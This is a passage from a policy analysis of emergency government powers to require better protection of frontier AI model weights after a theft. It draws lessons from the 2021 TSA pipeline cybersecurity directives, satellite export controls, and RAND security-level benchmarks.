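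The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, comes closest to the TSA's power. It was written to bring large data centres under security regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies to act when a cyber threat endangers national security. It covers the data centre that stores a model rather than the company that developed it. A minister could use it to secure weights in a British data centre, but most American developers keep their most important copies elsewhere.

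### The powers compared

| Power | Who holds it | What it needs | Speed | Can it require better security? | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directives | CISA | A threat to civilian federal systems | Same day | Only from federal agencies | Does not reach developers |
| Export licence letter | Commerce | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or an emerging technology essential to security | Same day to restrict; weeks to agree conditions | Indirectly, through licence conditions | Doubtful for remote use; stronger for weights |
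| Defense Production Act | President, through Commerce and others | A national defence need | Weeks | Reports, yes; protective measures, doubtful | Written to secure supplies |
| Emergency economic powers | President, through the Treasury and Commerce | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Same day | Hardly; mainly blocks foreign dealings | The 2026 tariff ruling; informational materials |
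| Defence contracts | Defense Department | A purchase | Weeks to months | Yes, from companies that sell to it | Claims of retaliation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach, or a serious risk found by evaluation | Months | Yes | Research exclusion; "adequate" undefined |
| British directions | Ministers | A national security need, and a company the statute covers | Days to weeks | Yes, within limits | Whether a developer is covered |

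The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. Commerce can immediately stop a developer from serving its customers, but no American agency can order the developer to reach SL4 within a week. The quickest realistic route to better security is to impose a restriction and then negotiate the terms for lifting it, as Commerce did without planning to in June. After a theft, those terms could easily include protecting the weights.

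The June episode is weaker evidence that officials would treat all developers this way. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, though Sam Altman said publicly that the process was not ideal. A company that had just lost its weights might also agree to stricter security without a letter from Commerce. That could protect its next model as well as a formal order would, but it would not require other developers to change anything.

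## Whether rules written in a hurry would fit the threat

If the Commerce Department required better security before a developer could resume business after a theft, officials would have to decide within days or weeks what to require. The pipeline directives of 2021 are the best evidence of how well an agency does this under pressure. The TSA wrote them quickly and without public comment, and a year later it had to rewrite the more demanding one.

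### The pipeline directive of July 2021

Operators saw the first directive, of May 2021, as a good first step and not much of a burden, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022). But it told them to check their defences against voluntary guidelines that were themselves incomplete. Gordon (2021), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office, pointed out that the guidelines left out key measures for reducing cyber risk. A company could therefore follow them completely and still have serious gaps in its defences.

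The second directive took effect on 26 July 2021 and required much more. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), operators had to adopt a set of specified protections, write a plan for limiting disruption during a cyberattack, and have an outside party review the design of their networks every year.

The TSA classed the text as sensitive and did not publish it, but CSO's *TSA issues second cybersecurity directive for pipeline companies* (2021) describes it based on accounts from people who had seen it. The directive required companies to change all their passwords. It also had requirements on antivirus software, macros (small programs inside office documents) and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Deadlines ran from 60 to 365 days. These people were surprised by how soon it was issued, because the TSA had said only a week earlier that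 it was many weeks away.

Most of these measures suit an office network, but pipelines also depend on small embedded computers that open valves and run pumps, and many of those cannot check a second proof of identity. Operators also faced limits on showing the directive to the contractors and vendors they relied on, which made compliance harder. Ron Fabela, whose company sells security for industrial equipment, complained of "kitchen sink requirements that just didn't apply to pipeline environments" in The Record's *TSA unveils updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines* (2022).

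Trade associations said the TSA had not consulted operators properly and that the measures might cause operational problems. Some members of Congress agreed. In October 2021, Republican senators including Rob Portman asked the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to review how the TSA had used its emergency power.

The directive let operators propose alternatives to its requirements. Parfomak and Jaikaran report that operators did so more than 380 times, which the TSA called unprecedented. The TSA's list of the most critical pipeline systems had about 100 entries, so if the directive covered roughly that many, operators made nearly four requests per system on average. According to SecurityWeek, the requests overwhelmed the agency's cybersecurity team. In December 2021 the TSA also changed its deadlines for installing software updates after operators objected.

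The directive also had merits. By the time the TSA rewrote it, the agency had received no notice that any requirement had disrupted a pipeline's operations. That is partly because companies could get permission to skip risky changes and use alternatives, but the harm that the trade associations predicted does not seem to have happened. Years of voluntary guidance and one very public failure had given operators warning and the agency good reason to begin with firm instructions. The inspector general concluded in 2023 that both directives should strengthen pipelines' defences if operators carried them out.

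### The rewrite and the permanent rule

On 21 July 2022 the TSA replaced most of the specified measures with a performance-based rule, which sets the required results and leaves the methods to the operator. Under TSA (2022), an operator must keep its pipeline controls running safely if hackers get into its office computers, keep unauthorised people out of critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and install security updates in good time. Each operator writes a plan for achieving this, which the TSA must approve. The agency also made the directive public.

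Flexibility can spare operators from replacing old equipment. A few months before the rewrite, the TSA let a large operator with more than 5,000 old devices at over 750 sites put a layer of access controls around them instead. The example comes from Duncan Greatwood, whose company sells security products to pipeline operators, so he had reason to present it favourably.

Flexible rules are harder to enforce, because the regulator has to judge every plan and then check that the company follows it. The inspector general found that several critical operators had missed at least one requirement of the 2021 directive, and that the TSA could not easily say which requirements remained unmet. The agency had no formal system for tracking them, according to HSToday.

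The Government Accountability Office found that the TSA could not measure whether its directives worked, and that they did not match NIST's recommended practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them. At a House hearing in November 2024, TSA officials acknowledged that the first directives had contained mistakes and said that working more closely with industry had since corrected them, as The Record's *TSA not monitoring transportation sector efforts to stop ransomware, watchdog says* reports.

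The permanent rule was still unfinished in June 2026, more than five years after the Colonial attack. It would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators and cost them an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulation could delay the rule further. In the meantime, the TSA had issued more than twenty cyber directives for pipelines and railways.

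Pipelines therefore got specific rules within 73 days and workable ones after about 14 months, which is a respectable record for an agency that had never regulated the subject. The same pace would be less reassuring for AI, because a pipeline company can survive an intrusion if fuel keeps flowing, but a developer can't undo even one theft of its weights.

### What an order could obtain, and by when

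*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) identifies about 38 distinct ways to attack a developer to get its weights. About a dozen are probably beyond criminals but within the reach of states. One unguarded route is usually enough to defeat the developer's security, so a rule that blocks thirty of these attacks may still fail.

The study lists eight urgent priorities and estimates that a developer could achieve most of them within about a year if it made the effort. The measures needed to stop the most capable attackers might take five years. The study does not break down the first year, so the 30-day and six-month rows below are estimates based on what each measure involves. The measures come from the study's priorities and RAND's benchmarks for its security levels.

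| Time | What an order could obtain | Whom it would help to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | A list of every copy of the weights, with spare copies deleted; fewer people with access; physical security keys for logging in; a record of every access; two people to approve sensitive actions | Opportunistic hackers and careless or tempted employees |
| Six months | Remaining copies moved to a few closely monitored systems; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; an insider-threat programme; attacks on the defences by a skilled outside team | Criminal groups and most insiders, if the developer also has the ordinary protections in place |
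| Years | Storage isolated from other networks; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; audited equipment throughout; new hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights; isolated networks for training and research | State hacking agencies |

The 30-day measures are mostly decisions and changes to settings, so an order could get them in place quickly. But a competent developer should already be taking them. Anthropic, for example, lists two-person authorisation among its protections. An emergency order would therefore help most at the companies with the weakest security, and it might change little at the developer whose weights were stolen.

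Six months of hard work could bring a company to SL3 or close to it. The December 2026 reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, so for them the gain might be small. SL4 requires everything in the lower levels plus hardware that companies have to design, buy and test. Even SL4 is meant to defend only against the kind of operation that leading state agencies can run more than 100 times a year. A state that badly wanted a particular model would presumably put more effort than that into stealing it.

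A developer could comply with an order demanding SL5 immediately only by disconnecting its best model from the internet, which would mean withdrawing it from customers. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. The government might want the model offline for a few weeks while investigators looked for intruders, but a lasting rule would end the business it was supposed to protect.

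AI tools may have shortened some of this work since 2024, particularly checking software for flaws. They help much less with delivering new hardware or constructing a secure building. Governments can help with money and priority, but setting a deadline does not by itself supply hardware that isn't yet available.

RAND also warns against using its benchmarks as a standard or a compliance regime. The benchmarks are suggestions for security teams, and RAND expects to correct them over time. Officials who had a week to write an order would probably copy them anyway, as the TSA relied on its own guidelines in May 2021. That would be better than inventing a list, provided companies could propose substitutes and someone competent was available to assess them.

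### The next model and the knowledge behind it

New security rules would protect only the models that come after the stolen one, but preventing a second theft might be worth more than undoing the first. A leading model loses its lead within months, and if the theft showed a foreign state that it could break into a developer's systems, the state would probably try to steal the successor too.

The thief may have taken more than the weights, however. An intruder who spends months inside a company can also read its research plans, training code and records of failed experiments, all of which help a rival build its next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to RAND's work on weights, examines how a developer could protect this knowledge and counts 44 ways to steal it. A company can keep its weights in a few secure places, but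 an insight may be in a document, a chat message or an employee's head, and someone can pass it on in a short conversation.

Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, letting each researcher see only what the work requires. Protection against capable states could also require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. Researchers would dislike these measures, which would probably slow them down because AI research depends on people learning from one another's results. An emergency order about weight files would be much easier to write and obey, but it would leave what researchers know exposed.

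### Rules that answer the last attack

Hurried rules tend to close the route that the last attacker used. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive told senators in June 2021 that the criminals had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Six weeks later, a TSA directive ordered operators to change their passwords and add multifactor authentication. These were reasonable reactions, but the TSA applied them far beyond the kind of system the criminals had entered, to equipment that couldn't support them.

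The response to a weight theft would depend heavily on how the thief got in. Officials would want background checks and searches if an employee had carried the weights out on a drive, and rules for suppliers if hackers had come through a computing supplier. Each of these responses could be justified and still leave most of the 38 routes unchanged, so an attacker could use another one.

A performance-based rule avoids this in principle. It could require a developer to keep its weights safe from a given class of attacker by whatever means, much as the European code of practice does with its security goals. But it is hard to prove that the developer has succeeded. A pipeline company can disconnect its office network for an afternoon and see whether the pumps keep working, but no such test can show that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal the weights. The best substitute is to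 have a very good team attack the developer and see how far it gets, though a team that finds no way in may have missed one.

RAND acknowledges that a company may follow every instruction in a loose framework and remain insecure, and that a detailed framework may distract it from dangers particular to its own systems. An emergency order would probably have to combine the two, with a short list of compulsory measures for the first month and a required level of security after that, which the regulator would test by attacking the company's defences.

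### Who would check

In 2024 the TSA had about 60 employees to oversee about 155 companies' cybersecurity. An official told the House that if inspectors had to read sensitive plans at each company's offices, a two-day visit might take a week and the agency would need a larger budget. There are far fewer frontier developers, so a small office might be enough to oversee them. But its staff would have to understand data centre hardware, AI research and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and the developers would compete to hire the same people.

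The federal government has much of this expertise, but it is spread across agencies. The NSA knows how state hackers work but does not regulate companies. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but reviewing export licences does little to prepare its staff to judge whether a server room could withstand a foreign state. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has specialists in testing AI models. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos*, a memo from the research institute IAPS, that CAISI lacks the legal authority and money its job requires. They recommend that Congress establish it in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

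A regulator could also become a target. At the House hearing, Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association objected to a proposal that pipeline companies send the TSA detailed descriptions of their networks and defences. If the agency stored all of this in one place, she said, "we might as well just give it to China or to Russia". She was speaking for companies that wanted less oversight, but there was a precedent for her concern, since Chinese hackers had already stolen the government's own personnel files. A file describing the defences around every leading AI model would be very valuable to a spy. Inspectors can reduce the danger by reading security plans at the company and taking away only their own conclusions, although this requires more staff.

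### Citizenship as a substitute for security

Officials can check a person's citizenship in minutes, and export law already treats foreigners differently, so an emergency rule would probably start with citizenship. The June 2026 letter did this when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models. The American satellite industry had long experience with this kind of rule.

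After the Hughes and Loral affair, commercial satellites moved from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's munitions list on 15 March 1999, so the law now treated even television satellites as weapons. Manufacturers needed the State Department's permission to sell a satellite, and generally also to discuss its technical details with a foreigner, whether a customer in Europe or an engineer in their own office. Most of the new paperwork concerned friendly countries, although the scandal had been about launches in China.

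The French company Alcatel took advantage by advertising satellites without controlled American parts, and in April 2005 a Chinese rocket launched one of them, Apstar 6. The Aerospace Industries Association later estimated that American manufacturers had lost $21 billion in satellite sales between 1999 and 2009. That figure may overstate the rule's effect, because the association lobbies for those manufacturers and demand for satellites had also fallen after the telecoms boom ended. But the rule did encourage foreign companies to design American technology out of their products.

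In 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that most communications satellites could return to the Commerce Department's lighter controls without harming national security. Congress allowed this in a law signed in January 2013, and the change took effect in November 2014, more than 15 years after the original move. But the most sensitive satellites stayed on the munitions list, and American satellites still could not be sent to China for launch.

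The controls achieved the limited aim of keeping American satellites and engineers away from Chinese rockets, but they did not stop China from building a successful space industry. A similar rule could hurt AI developers more than the controls hurt satellite makers, which mainly lost foreign customers, because developers would also lose staff.

A citizenship rule would not stop a hacker working from abroad, and it would not cover Americans. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who spied for Moscow for years, were both citizens. Nationality still matters, since a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home, and a developer should consider that when deciding whom to trust with its weights. But RAND's benchmarks rely mainly on limiting access to as few people as possible and monitoring all of them, which is harder than checking passports and would catch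 more thieves. A ban on foreigners, like the polygraphs at the nuclear laboratories, could reassure legislators while adding little protection.

### Writing the rules beforehand

Many of these faults come from haste, so an obvious remedy is to prepare the rules in advance. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security profession. They found that regimes work less well when any one of four elements is weak: a capable lead organisation, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or means of enforcement. The TSA's experience in 2021 fits this finding, since it had strong legal authority but was short of staff and systematic checks.

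Mitch and colleagues then set out four approaches for AI. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| Approach | Who would have to comply | Security | Burden on industry | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High; meant to stop states | Heavy | Congress passes a law |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | The White House budget office issues guidance |
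| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Light | Companies agree on a shared body and standards |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low, and only in some areas | None | Agencies and companies agree to cooperate |

Only government-enforced standards would produce the kind of emergency mandate in question. A new institute in the Commerce Department would register the developers of high-risk models and sort them into tiers. Each developer would submit a security plan and quarterly reports, and the institute would inspect developers and send government hackers to test their defences. Penalties would rise with the seriousness of the failure, up to an order to suspend operations. If such an institute already existed when a theft happened, it could tighten the requirements knowing every developer's weaknesses.

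This approach needs an act of Congress, which nobody can count on before a theft. It also leaves the hardest part, specifying detailed security controls, for later. Mitch and colleagues expect the regime to develop those controls as knowledge improves, drawing on NIST standards that might not yet exist. A law passed in the month after a theft could therefore create the institute without giving it a list of what to require.

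Authorisation for federal use could start sooner, since the government can set conditions for its own purchases without a new law. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict terms might drive developers away from government work, so the standards would probably have to be less strict. Assessors could still learn how to inspect an AI developer, and officials could find out which requirements made no sense before imposing them on developers that had not agreed to them.

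Rosen and Covino focus on the missing technical knowledge. In a memo written after Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, they ask the White House to speed up work on standards for high-security AI data centres. They also propose a small pilot in which the government and companies would run a model under advanced protection to learn whether this is practical and what it costs. The results would be very useful to anyone who later had to write an order, because an official who demanded isolated storage or special hardware today would be guessing about both the price and the delay.

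To address the shortage of experts, the memo also proposes a reserve of specialists who already have security clearances, and an emergency council that could call on them when an incident passed a defined level of severity. They would assess the threat and advise on the government's plans. This could prevent a repeat of some of the TSA's mistakes in July 2021, when people who knew the equipment saw the requirements too late. But neither the council nor the reserve would have power over developers, and the memo keeps the NSA's help with their security voluntary.

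Ortega's 24-hour incident regime would give a federal agency that power and alert officials to thefts that only the victim knew about. It would not settle what the agency should order. An agency that could act quickly but had no tested requirements might repeat the July 2021 directive.

The proposals would work better together. Congress would have to provide the authority, and the pilot and the reserve would help the agency use it sensibly. The agency could then draft an order that requires the 30-day measures at once and the six-month measures on a fixed schedule, while letting companies apply for alternatives. It could take public comments on the draft before any theft, as the TSA in effect did with its airport rule.

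Prepared rules can also go out of date. The TSA revised its pipeline guidelines in April 2021, a month before the Colonial attack, and they still lacked key protections. AI developers change their hardware and methods much faster than pipeline operators, so somebody would have to test and revise the draft rules at least every year. Agencies often neglect this work between crises, and a new administration could easily cut it.

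### Whether to wait for a theft

Anne Neuberger, one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study, wants the government to require better security from the labs without waiting for a crisis. The long lead times are the best argument for her position. If protection against states takes five years, a developer that starts after a theft will be exposed for most of the time when the government most wants its models safe, however well officials draft the emergency order.

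Commercial incentives might produce the same protection without a mandate. Developers want to protect their most valuable property, have the money and talent to do it, and in several cases have published commitments to raise security as their models improve. Mitch and colleagues take this argument seriously but doubt that incentives are enough to stop states. The published commitments differ in when they require more protection and what that protection includes. In a race, a company that spends time on security may also fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A common rule would at least remove the competitive advantage of neglecting security.

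The same paper lists the costs of a mandate. Strict standards could favour rich companies and keep smaller ones out of the market. They could also slow the leading American developers and so help competitors in China that face no similar rules. Few AI security failures have caused great harm to society, so it is hard to show in advance that the benefits would justify the expense.

Congress could largely solve the problem for smaller firms with a threshold, like the spending test in the FRONTIER Act. Companies that publish their weights have no secret files to guard. A threshold would still discourage some firms from growing past it, and SL4 would cost a company that had just crossed it a much larger share of its income than it would cost Google.

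The cost in speed is more serious, because the strictest measures interfere with research itself. A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Suppose that a theft would wipe out a lead of 7.5 months, and that better security would delay American developers by one month. The delay would pay for itself if the security reduced the chance of such a theft by more than

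1 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 percentage points. With a delay of three months, the reduction would have to be 40 points. This counts only the lead over China and ignores what a thief might do with the model, so it makes security look less worthwhile than it is. It also assumes that the thief has enough computing power to use the weights fully, which makes security look more worthwhile.

The measures in the first two rows of the table pass this test easily because they would delay research by only days or weeks. There is little reason to put them off until after a theft. The case for requiring full protection against state attackers now is much less certain, since nobody knows how much isolated networks and restricted research would slow a developer. That uncertainty is a reason to run the pilot soon and to order the hardware that takes longest to develop. Neither step would require Congress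 to decide yet how much of the research itself to isolate.
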